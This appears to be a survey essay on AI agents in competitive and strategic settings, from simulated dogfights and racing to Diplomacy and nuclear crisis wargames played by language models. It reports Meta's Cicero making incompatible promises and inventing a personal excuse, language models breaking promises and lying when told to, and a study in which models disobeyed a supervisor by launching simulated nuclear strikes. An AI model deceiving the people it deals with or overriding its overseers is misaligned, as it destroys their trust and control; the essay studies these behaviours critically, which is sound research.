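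Even an agent that values both aircraft equally should turn down an immediate attack that works 60% of the time if it would win 80% of the time by waiting. Bell's remark describes how readily the agent attacked, but it doesn't prove that every attack was the best move available.

The calculation needs a separate penalty for collisions, because a penalty for being shot down does not cover them. Suppose a head-on attack has a 60% chance of a kill, a 38% chance of being shot down and a 2% chance of a collision. If the agent gives a kill and its own loss equal weight and ignores collisions, the attack is worth 0.60 − 0.38, or 0.22 kills. The agent would break off only if the collision penalty were greater than the value of 11 kills.

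### The X-62A flights

DARPA next tested AI agents in a real aircraft, where a collision could kill people. The aircraft, the X-62A, is a modified F-16 that experimental software can fly. In September 2023 it flew against an ordinary F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes these as the first such tests of AI in the air.

The X-62A carried safety pilots who could switch the AI off, but they never had to take over, according to AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight*. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and later moved on to nose-to-nose passes. Edwards Air Force Base, where the tests took place, says the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second from colliding.

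The AI also had to follow the training rules that protect human pilots. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports DARPA's statement that the AI broke none of them. The closest pass was at four times the usual minimum distance in the Air Force manual. The manual also tells pilots approaching head-on to turn right where possible so that they pass safely. If the tests applied the manual's limits on gun attacks without exceptions, the AI could not have used the kind of shots that won the 2020 match.

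The flights show that an AI agent can dogfight under such rules, but not how much the rules reduced its chance of winning. The program manager declined to give the results because they were classified, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The magazine also reported that the AI had trained in "billions" of simulations with a range of conditions and rules of engagement, which suggests that its designers built some limits into training instead of relying only on the safety pilots.

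Fortune (2024) reported that by May 2024 the X-62A had made about two dozen more such flights, and that some versions of the AI were already beating human pilots. A useful comparison would be the same agent's record in simulation with and without the training rules. Comparing the X-62A with Heron's agent cannot isolate the rules' effect, because the software, aircraft and information also differed.

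### Gran Turismo Sophy and racing etiquette

Collision rules are harder to write for car racing, because drivers have to get close to pass and blame for contact can depend on small details. Wurman and colleagues (2022) describe in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* how they handled this for Gran Turismo Sophy, Sony AI's agent for the PlayStation racing game.

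Sophy earned rewards for progress around the track and for passing other cars. It lost points for leaving the track, hitting a wall, or colliding with another car. It received separate, additional penalties for hitting a car from behind and for contact that judges would probably consider unsporting.

Early versions of Sophy drove either too roughly or too timidly, and Wurman and colleagues took several attempts to find the right balance. Because racing etiquette has no exact definition of fault, they penalised every collision, whoever caused it, and added a further penalty for the kinds that human judges would probably punish.

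The size of the collision penalty is hard to choose. In a simplified example where passing a car earns 1 point and a collision loses 5, the agent should try to pass whenever the chance of a collision is below 20%. If a collision loses 20 points, it should try only when the chance is below 5%. Under the same penalty, a more precise driver can attempt more passes because each one is less likely to end in a collision. A penalty that makes an early version of the agent suitably careful may therefore make a more skilful version look aggressive.

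In July 2021, a team of four Sophy cars lost to four of the world's best Gran Turismo drivers, 86 points to 70. The Sophy team won the October rematch 104 to 52. Between the two events, the designers had enlarged the network and changed the rewards and the practice opponents, so the improvement cannot be credited to better collision penalties alone.

### Swift and drone racing

Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich, flew in the physical world, where a collision could damage it. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, trained it in simulation to fly through a series of gates as fast as possible. It received rewards for progress towards the next gate and a penalty for crashing. In real races it used its own camera and motion sensors.

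Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions and set the fastest time. Eight of its ten losses followed a collision, four with the opponent and four with a gate, and it lost the other two because it was slower. It therefore lost 32% of its races after a collision. This figure leaves out any crashes in races Swift won, and it does not show that Swift was more reckless than the champions, who also crashed.

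Kaufmann and colleagues write that human pilots adjust their risk to their position in the race, and may slow down when they have a safe lead. Swift did not take its opponent into account, so it tried to finish as fast as it could whether it was ahead or behind.

Swift's training rewarded speed rather than winning, so it would fly at full speed even if its opponent had crashed and it only needed to finish. Suppose its chance of crashing were 15% at full speed and 3% at a careful pace. Slowing down would then raise its chance of winning from 85% to 97%. AlphaGo, which was trained to win, gave up points to protect a lead.

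In April 2025 an autonomous drone from Delft University of Technology beat three former champions of the Drone Champions League in a knockout contest in Abu Dhabi. A drone that is faster than its opponent can slow down somewhat once it leads and still win, but it will learn to do so only if its training rewards winning the race and it can detect its opponent's position.

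## Diplomacy agents, 2020 to 2026

In the board game Diplomacy, the other players can penalize an attacker by no longer cooperating with it, whereas a racing agent's designers set its penalty for collisions. A Diplomacy agent that calculates well but misjudges how people will respond can attack far too often. DORA, which learned only through self-play, had this problem. Later agents stayed closer to human play, and in 2022 one of them, Meta's Cicero, played at a strong human level while negotiating in English.

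### The game

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres. Each power starts with three or four centres and one army or fleet per centre. A player wins by controlling 18 centres.

Each turn, the players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit, and a fleet can also carry an army across water. Each unit has a strength of 1, and each valid support adds 1 (Every, *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy*, 2025). There is no luck, so a player often needs a neighbour's help to take a defended province.

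Players negotiate in private before each turn, but their promises aren't binding. Since only one player can win outright, alliances tend to end in betrayal. In the "no-press" variant, players send no messages and can signal their intentions only through their orders.

### What DORA learned from self-play

An agent that learns an equilibrium strategy for Diplomacy through self-play can still fail among players who have learned a different one. Suppose two allies could capture either of two provinces, but only if one attacks and the other supports that attack. Either attack works if both allies expect it, but an agent that has learned to expect the first will fail with an ally who has learned to expect the second. This problem doesn't arise in a two-player contest such as Go, where no opponent can beat an equilibrium strategy on average.

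In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained DORA without human games. One of its neural networks proposes orders, and another predicts each player's final score. On each turn, DORA looks one turn ahead and calculates an approximate equilibrium among the proposed orders. During training, it also tried small changes to its best orders, because a player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders and random guesses rarely find a good one.

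In a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, DORA beat top human players with an average score of 78% over 26 games, after a correction for luck. Like KataGo, it still had weaknesses, and a program trained only to exploit DORA won 86–91% of its games, depending on DORA's search settings.

DORA did much worse in the seven-player game when the other players had different habits. Bakhtin and colleagues tested it against SearchBot, a 2020 agent that had learned from human games, and against a separately trained copy of DORA. Seven equally good players would each score 14.3% on average.

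| One player | Six opponents | Average score of the one player |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | Second DORA | 7.5% |
| Second DORA | DORA | 3.2% |

The last two rows are the clearest evidence that conventions caused the problem. Both versions of DORA came from the same training method, so a difference in skill cannot easily explain why each did badly when all its opponents were copies of the other.

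### The human anchor

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, found that DORA's first choice matched only 29.1% of the orders that humans gave. Their own method, piKL, uses a human anchor. It first trains a network to imitate human players, then looks for a strategy that maximises

expected score − λ × distance from the human strategy

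The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities differs from another. After enough rounds of calculation, the agent chooses each action a with a probability proportional to

τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ)

Here τ(a) is the probability that a human would choose action a, and Q(a) is the action's estimated value. A large λ makes the agent copy human habits almost regardless of value, and as λ shrinks, smaller advantages in value are enough to outweigh those habits.

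For example, suppose a player can keep an alliance or attack the ally, and humans attack 10% of the time. Attacking would raise the player's expected score by 5 percentage points in one position and lower it by 5 percentage points in another.

| λ | Chance of attacking when it gains 5 points | Chance of attacking when it loses 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 10% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 15% | 6% |
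| 0.02 | 58% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 94% | 0.1% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0% |

Reducing λ makes the agent more likely than a human to betray an ally in the first position and less likely in the second. It removes the human tendencies to keep an alliance that is no longer useful and to attack out of anger or by mistake.

Whether an attack benefits the attacker depends partly on how the other players respond. DeepMind's *AI for the board game Diplomacy* reports that punishing broken promises helped keep its negotiating agents honest. In the example, enough punishment would make attacking an ally worse for the agent than keeping the alliance, so a calculating agent would keep it.

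With a weak anchor to human play (λ = 0.001), piKL scored about 5% more against human-style opponents than the same kind of search without an anchor, and it predicted human orders better. AlphaStar's human anchor mainly helped it explore and keep its strategies varied.

### Four agents against 62 humans

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, combined the anchor with self-play to train two versions of an agent called Diplodocus. On most turns, Diplodocus modeled each player's λ as between 0.0001 and 0.1, but it chose its own orders with λ at 0.0001. It therefore gave more weight to its expected score, and less to imitating humans, than it predicted the other players would.

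The researchers then ran a no-press tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had six humans and one agent, and the humans did not know which player was the agent.

| Agent | Training | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a strong human anchor | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with an anchor that was sometimes very weak | 26% | 3 |
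| BRBot | Learned to exploit an imitation of human players | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% | 32 |

Each agent played 50 games, and the standard errors were 3 or 4 percentage points. Bakhtin and colleagues say the results do not conclusively show that Diplodocus is better than the best humans. The results also do not clearly show whether Diplodocus or BRBot is stronger, although Diplodocus was well ahead of BRBot in a larger test against other programs. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that BRBot relied too much on mistakes that its model of human play made but real people seldom make. Ataraxos's search had a similar weakness in Stratego when it adapted too closely to patterns in its own network's play.

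Three expert players reviewed seven games by each agent without knowing which agent was which. One wrote that DORA "routinely picked fights" in places where it should not have been. Another complained that it attacked too many players at once without considering that they would turn against it. The third thought it failed to allow for vindictive opponents. DORA never faced vindictive humans in training, so it probably underestimated how much its attacks would hurt its own position. By these accounts, DORA was more aggressive than good human players, and this was a mistake.

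The experts agreed less about Diplodocus. One called Diplodocus-High "practical" and "boring", and Diplodocus-Low exceptional but sometimes too aggressive for a tournament. A second thought Diplodocus-Low was very weak because it abandoned its own position for "questionable adventures". These comments fit the idea that a weaker anchor in training produces bolder play, but the second expert also saw Diplodocus-High pick fights with everyone in some games.

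The first expert suspected that Diplodocus-Low took risks because of how its training scored each game. If nobody reaches 18 centres, a player's share of the game's single point is

C² / (sum of all players' C²)

where C is the player's number of centres. Suppose a player has 5 centres and five rivals share the other 29 almost equally. The player's score is about 13%. A gamble with an even chance of ending on 9 centres or 1 leaves the average at 5, but raises the average score to about 20% if the rivals still share the rest almost equally. An agent that maximises this score should take the gamble, although it increases outcome variance and may look reckless to someone who counts centres.

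### Cicero

Cicero played the full game, including negotiation. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes how it combined a planner anchored to human play with a language model trained on messages from about 40,000 human games. The planner predicted every player's orders from the board and the conversations, then chose orders for Cicero. The language model wrote messages to fit this plan, and filters removed messages that were nonsensical, inconsistent with the plan or likely to hurt Cicero's position. Cicero planned again whenever it sent or received a message.

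Meta entered Cicero anonymously in an online league between August and October 2022. In 40 games it sent 5,277 messages, scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Cicero therefore played at a strong human level, but these results don't show that it was superhuman, because the average league player is far from the best in the world and a player in the top 10% can still be weaker than the best humans.

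Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) go further in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, writing that Cicero's results strongly suggest "super-human strategy". They ran 24 fast games in which Cicero took every seat that a human did not fill, and Cicero won 20. It also finished with more centres on average than humans playing the same power. The gap was largest for Austria (7.9 against 1.0) and smallest for Italy (4.1 against 3.9).

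But copies of Cicero filled 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 of the 24 games if they had been only as good as the humans. Winning 20 of them is still good evidence that Cicero was stronger than these opponents under these conditions. However, the humans had ten minutes per turn to negotiate with up to six other players, which favours a program that can write messages quickly. The study included some top players, but it did not test Cicero in a long match against the best of them at a normal pace.

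Cicero's advantage came mostly from its orders rather than its messages. Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, in which three copies could send messages and four could not. The best form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres, with a margin of error that included zero, while playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8.

Humans were also more persuasive than Cicero. The researchers recorded each player's planned moves before the negotiations and counted a suggestion as successful if the recipient adopted a move that was not in the original plan. Humans persuaded other humans in 21.1% of attempts, while Cicero persuaded humans in 10.9%. Humans persuaded Cicero in only 8.6% of attempts, so it was harder to influence than humans were.

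### Was Cicero honest?

Cicero's designers tried to make it honest by basing its messages on the orders it planned to give. Bakhtin and colleagues write that this choice "maximizes Cicero's honesty", at the risk of revealing an attack to its victim. The filters could reduce that risk by blocking a message, so Cicero could stay silent about an attack without saying anything false.

Cicero's moves could differ from what it had told other players for two reasons. It could promise one player something, then change its plan after receiving a message from another player, without telling the first. Its plan also covered only the current turn. For later turns, the language model relied on predictions of what a human would do, so a promise about next year might not match what the planner later chose.

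Peter Park, who reviewed Cicero's games for a survey of AI deception, rejected the claim that Cicero was honest. "We found that Meta's AI had learned to be a master of deception," he told the Missoula Current. *We need to talk about Cicero*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses examples from Park's survey. In one, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded. The survey calls this premeditated because the agreement with Germany came first.

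Defenders reply that Cicero changes its mind but does not deceive. That could explain a promise that Cicero broke after new information arrived, but it poorly explains a promise that conflicted with an agreement already in place. England was misled either way, and Cicero's recorded plan when it wrote to England would help to show why. If the plan already included helping Germany against England, the honesty mechanism had failed. Otherwise, Cicero had made two incompatible agreements.

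In another example, Cicero had been offline for a while and explained its absence with a story about a girlfriend. This falsehood can't be excused as a change of plan. The designers had tied Cicero's messages to its orders, but that did not stop the language model from inventing facts about itself, as a human player might.

These examples show that Cicero sometimes misled people, but not how often. Wongkamjan and colleagues measured the rate by using software to compare promised moves with actual orders.

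| Sender and recipient | Messages | Messages flagged as broken commitments | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that humans were more deceptive than Cicero. But Cicero wrote about twice as many messages per game as a human, which lowers its rate per message. The difference almost disappears if broken commitments to other copies of Cicero are included, with about 1.3 per game for each Cicero player and 1.4 for each human. Only about half of the messages that the software flagged were real broken commitments, and it missed promises that weren't about specific moves, such as agreements to form an alliance. The data therefore don't support a strong conclusion about whether Cicero or the humans were more honest.

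Humans trusted Cicero less than they trusted each other. They suspected 14.4% of its messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other humans, although they were very poor at spotting real lies. They also reported lying to Cicero more often, in about 5% of their messages, compared with 2% of their messages to humans. Everyone knew that programs were playing, and people became good at identifying them during a game. As in the live auction and in matches against KataGo, humans played differently when they thought they faced a machine.

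### Language models as players

By 2025, general-purpose language models could play the full game without special training. Alex Duffy and others had models compete in public, 18 of them according to Product Hunt's *AI Diplomacy*. In June 2025, the publication Every reported that the most successful models "learned to lie, deceive, and betray".

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) tested such models more systematically. The tested model always played France, usually against six copies of a small model. The models were not superhuman, and the study had no human players for comparison. The game rejected 6–14% of the models' orders as invalid.

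To measure betrayal, the researchers used another language model to find promises in the messages and check them against the orders that followed. Of the four models they examined, Moonshot's Kimi K2 broke the largest share of its promises, averaging 51%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the smallest, averaging 35%. The table shows the share of each kind of promise that the models broke.

| Model | Not to attack | To stay neutral | To attack together | To support a unit | Tone of messages |
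|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% | Mild throughout |
| Mistral Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% | Mild throughout |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% | Increasingly hostile |
| Kimi K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% | Hostile early, then steady |

Duffy and colleagues think that the models broke the promises that would have limited them most. But some of the "betrayals" in the last two columns of percentages may simply have been errors. Keeping a promise of support requires a precise order, whereas a player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing. In a 2025 version of the study, Duffy and colleagues note that the models rarely gave support orders and often got them wrong.

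Attacking a player after promising not to is better evidence of treachery. Kimi K2 broke almost half of its promises not to attack. It also promised joint attacks more often than the other models did, but that explains little of its high overall rate of broken promises. If it had made the same mix of promises as Gemini, it would still have broken about 48% of them.

These figures come from only eight games per model, and for every model except Kimi K2 the rate varied widely from game to game. In the researchers' check of the judging method on 50 messages, different runs of the judge agreed 84% of the time. Many promises can come from the same alliance in one game, so counting promises overstates the amount of evidence.

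The evidence on how other models play is also limited. OpenAI's o3 scored highest in a benchmark of 20 games per model, with 41.2 to Kimi K2's 40.6, but the margins of error were about 3 points or more. Other players stayed on good terms with o3 even when it had a large army. Duffy and colleagues suspected that these good relations made o3 less likely to take its allies' territory. When they removed negotiation, o3's lead over Kimi K2 grew from 0.65 points to 3.1, which fits their explanation but doesn't prove it.

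Most models rated the other powers as increasingly hostile as they gained territory. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was the exception. That suggests a more cooperative outlook, but the ratings are the model's own descriptions of its relationships, which may differ from how it treated its neighbours.

Xataka On's *A programmer had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other AI models play* warns against reading loyalty or betrayal into what it regards as statistical patterns. Counting broken promises is useful whether or not a model has intentions. The more serious problem with these descriptions of the models' characters is that a few sentences of instruction can change how a model plays.

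Duffy and colleagues rewrote the instructions in three steps to encourage attacks. With the original prompt, Mistral Small ordered its units to hold their positions 58.9% of the time. This fell to 45.8% with instructions to support its own attacks first, to 40.8% with a prompt that described nearly every hold as "a wasted turn", and to 24.1% with the last version, which described units as "conquistadors, not castle guards".

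The more aggressive prompt also helped another small model, Devstral Small, win nine of ten games as France instead of three. If the prompt had no effect, a difference this large would occur only about 2% of the time. But the final prompt also gave more examples of valid support orders, so the improvement did not come from aggression alone. The models had been too passive by default, which Duffy and colleagues attribute to a lack of Diplomacy strategy in their training data. The wording of a prompt could matter just as much when researchers measure escalation in simulated crises.

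In a separate experiment, the researchers told models playing Turkey to win over six hostile powers by a particular method, such as reasoning, apologising or lying. Lies and apologies worked better than reasoning or appeals to fairness, though all six powers were played by copies of Mistral Small. This shows that the models could deceive when told to, but not that they would choose to.

Larger samples are feasible. *So Long Sucker*, a LessWrong post, reports 162 games between four models in January 2026. To win the game they played, a player must eventually betray an ally, so the results can show how well a model betrays but not whether it would do so when it could win honestly.

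## Language models in simulated crises and contests, 2023 to 2026

The general-purpose language models that played Diplomacy had no special training for the game, and neither did the models that researchers have had play poker or run imaginary countries and rival AI companies. A language model first learns to predict text, then trains on tasks and on human ratings of its answers. Before a game, it receives a prompt that describes the rules, its role and sometimes its goal. AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning at Go, but a language model has to infer from the prompt what counts as doing well. Its boldness can therefore come from the texts it learned from, the human ratings or the wording of the prompt.

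Most of these models are also not superhuman at these games, so their behaviour is evidence about how AI systems differ from people, but not about how great skill affects a player's style.

### The first crisis simulations

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and co-authors had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make decisions for invented nations in scenarios that included invasions and cyberattacks. All five initially escalated by a statistically significant amount. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and violent or nuclear actions were rare but appeared with most of the models. The same paper describes similar results from a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 later models, which sometimes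 disobeyed a supervisor's orders by launching simulated nuclear strikes.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and co-authors, compared language models with national security experts in a two-move simulated crisis between the United States and China, with 21 possible actions. The two groups agreed on about half of the actions. They differed systematically on the rest, in ways that depended on the model.

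The models' aggressiveness also changed depending on whether the researchers asked for a simulated discussion among the players or only for the team's decision. The simulated discussions had little of the interaction of a real team. Telling the models about the players' backgrounds and preferences made no significant difference, even for extreme traits such as pacifism. The models therefore failed to reproduce much of the variety among human players, regardless of how aggressive the models were on average.

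### Payne's nuclear crisis games

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran the most widely discussed of these experiments. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

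On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, which ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne gave each action a number that the models could not see. Limited nuclear use was 450, a threat against major cities was 850, and all-out nuclear war was 1,000. Nuclear-level actions had a 5–15% chance of becoming more extreme than the model had chosen.

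| Model | Games in which it reached 450 or more | 850 or more | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached 450 in 20 of the 21 games (95%). In the other game, two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns and neither went beyond a nuclear warning. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars were accidents that followed lesser nuclear actions, while Gemini started its one all-out war deliberately. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when losing.

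Payne describes the 95% figure as the rate of tactical nuclear use, but it may be slightly too high. Two of the actions above 450 are threats, so the figure would also include a player who threatened cities without firing anything. Payne notes three cases in which a strategic threat came before any nuclear use.

Payne's experiment had no human players. Payne cites a study by Lamparth and co-authors as showing that models were "significantly more aggressive" than human experts, but the study concluded only that they can be. Payne also calls the rates of nuclear use high by historical standards, but unlike real leaders, the models played until one side won.

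### What the games rewarded

The rules rewarded escalation. After each turn, the side that had chosen the more extreme action generally gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A side won outright when its lead reached 5 points. Until one side had used a nuclear weapon, a threat against cities earned only as much territory as an ordinary nuclear threat, so using a weapon made later threats against cities more valuable. The models did not see the numbers, but they did see the result of each turn.

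To win, a player therefore had to escalate further than its opponent at some point. Claude did this in games without a deadline and won all six that it played against the other models. GPT-5.2 showed restraint in those games and lost all four that it played. A human trying to win under the same rules would have had the same incentive to escalate, so the high rate of escalation could reflect competent play as much as a preference for nuclear war.

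GPT-5.2 won six of its eight games with a deadline. In those games, the median for its most extreme action rose from 175, which meant moving nuclear weapons forward, to 900. Payne concludes that the model is restrained but becomes dangerous under time pressure. The rise also fits the rule that a player who is behind should gamble, because the side with less territory at the deadline was certain to lose.

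But the two sets of games also differed in other ways. One deadline prompt said that the side that struck first "will likely survive and dominate", and another said that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario. In a contest over minerals, which had a deadline but no threat to the nation's survival, GPT-5.2's most extreme actions were between 450 and 725, compared with between 950 and 1,000 in the first-strike scenario. The alarming text therefore probably added to the effect of the deadline.

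### Changing the goal

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) expected to find the same escalation when they put models in charge of two nuclear powers with a border dispute. In the first version, the models set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of picking from a list. The two sides avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons, and the models avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. The models used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

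League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from the game's objective and not the model's disposition. They do not claim to have shown this, because they ran each version only a few times and changed at least two features of Payne's design. However, the order to win is the only change they describe between their second and third versions.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, give a different explanation, based on training data. The classic texts on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been published about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, while the doubts they express in private seldom reach a training set. The two explanations are compatible, since a goal in the prompt could make a model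 try to win and its training data could determine which methods it considers.

Freeform games also need a referee to decide what each move achieves. In *Position*, Matlin (2026) warns that a language model in this role can introduce escalation of its own, because its text determines what happens in the simulated world.

### Asking the same question many times

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) removed the scoring in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They asked eight models to advise a nuclear-armed state in 76 crisis scenarios, with five options ranging from no escalation to nuclear use. They varied the state and the wording, and gave each prompt to every model five times. Each model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers, but a nuclear threat in 8–22%.

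Both this study and Payne's tested GPT-5.2. Their results differ partly because Payne's were counted by game and this study's by answer, and a game offers many chances to use a nuclear weapon. An average game in Payne's tournament had two players and about 16 turns. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47% of games would include at least one. The reported figure was 95%. The rest of the gap could come from the scoring, the pressure of a long conflict or the other differences between the models and prompts.

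Models also gave the same answer in all five runs of an identical prompt only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A few games are therefore weak evidence of how a model tends to behave. Models recommended nuclear threats or strikes 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be appropriate, since real states have different nuclear policies. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic strike significantly raised the rate for three of the eight models, by at most 8 percentage points.

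Jensen and colleagues did not collect human answers, so their results cannot show whether the models were more or less cautious than experts would have been. They recommend that future work add an expert baseline, and they do not claim that any model is suited to nuclear decisions.

Other studies found larger effects of wording. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models in a dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more after text that primed them for coercion, while text about norms strongly reduced escalation. The study counted harsh statements and economic pressure as escalation, so its measure is much milder than Payne's. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

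The model version can matter as much as the prompt. Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, asked models whether to destroy a missile battery about to kill 1,000 of their own civilians, if the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attacked in none of 32 trials when the enemy civilians were American, in 21 when they were from a fictional country, and in 27 when they were Chinese or Iranian. Claude Opus 5.5, from the same generation, did not show this pattern, and Claude Haiku 5.5 showed a weaker form of it. This was one writer's informal test, but a difference as large as that between 0 and 27 out of 32 is very unlikely to be chance. The results also suggest that findings from simulations with invented countries, which most crisis simulations use, may not carry over to real ones.

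### Would a model treat the crisis as fiction?

A model might escalate because it treats the crisis as a story or a game, in which nobody dies and a dramatic move is in character. Payne's prompts invited this to some extent, since one leader's profile described him as unpredictable and "prone to dramatic gestures". Gemini, playing this leader, wrote that it knew when it was "performing for the cameras". Claude justified an aggressive opening by citing the prompt, writing that "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity may not come again".

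Payne answers a related criticism, that the Cold War setting primed the models, by noting that each model played both sides and kept its own style. Different models also behaved very differently when given the same text. This is good evidence that the prompt did not determine the result, but it does not show that any of the models treated the stakes as real, because they could have been playing the same role in different ways.

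Human players have a similar problem. League and Dawson write that wargames give people "a strong bias toward action that runs contrary to reality". These experiments should therefore compare models with people playing the same game, not with leaders in a real crisis. Researchers could also label the same decision as fiction, a training exercise or a live event, and see whether a model's choices change. How a model behaves towards real targets is even stronger evidence.

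NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a wargame in which humans played NATO members against an AI-run Russian team. The AI put sustained pressure on them. But its designers had given it a model of Russian priorities and limits on escalation, so its behaviour partly reflected their view of Russia. The humans also played a different side, which limits any comparison between them and the AI.

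### A race to develop AI

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, compared language models with 341 people from an earlier experiment by Domingos and Han. In the main version of the game, two companies race to develop AI. Each round, each company chooses Safe, which moves it forward by 1, or Unsafe, which moves it forward by 1.5 and earns it more that round. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average. The company in front at the end wins a prize of 100, or the two share it if they are tied.

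A winner may then lose everything. The chance of this is the share of its choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum chance that the experimenters set at 10%, 60% or 90% for each race. A company that finishes behind keeps its earnings from the rounds. These rules determine the average payoffs for players who never change their choice.

| Own choice | Opponent's choice | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
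|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

At the lowest risk level, always choosing Unsafe does better than always choosing Safe, whatever the opponent does. At the higher levels, each player does better by matching the other. But mixing the two choices can do better than always making the same one. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, a player who chooses Unsafe once against an opponent who always chooses Safe wins the whole prize unless a 10% risk of losing it comes true, for an average payoff of about 99.

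Some models were bolder than people and others were less bold. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for humans. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 33% of the time overall, but it did so nearly always when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. That policy is extreme, but it broadly fits the payoffs in the table.

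Humans varied much more than any one model. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of play and found eleven common patterns. The humans' games included all eleven, while the Claude Opus 5 games that they compared all fell into two. Some of this gap is expected, as in the Bleeding Edge study, but a model used to stand in for a population would miss most of the variety even if its average were right.

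Pham and colleagues assigned each model a personality by adding a description of the company's executive to the prompt, at one of six levels from cautious to risk-seeking. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. The human participants took a test of risk preference before playing, and their scores were almost uncorrelated with how often they chose Unsafe (a correlation of −0.015). The description therefore works as an instruction, and the resulting choices do not reveal the model's own preference.

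This seems to conflict with Lamparth and co-authors' finding that descriptions of the players made no difference. They used older models, and their descriptions applied to members of a simulated team rather than to the one executive whose decisions the model was making. Either difference could explain the contrast.

Pham and colleagues also found that a model can recall the rules without being able to follow the game. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17% of the time. When they told the same game through different stories, its share of Unsafe choices ranged from zero to about a third. Qwen was not one of the seven models compared with humans. Those models might make similar errors, but this test doesn't show whether they do.

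In races with three to five companies, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. A player trying to win might also take more risks when behind. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about equally often in both positions, 87% of the time when last and 84% when leading or tied. A rule that predicts one model's risk-taking can therefore fail for another model from the same developer.

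### Spotting an opponent's habits

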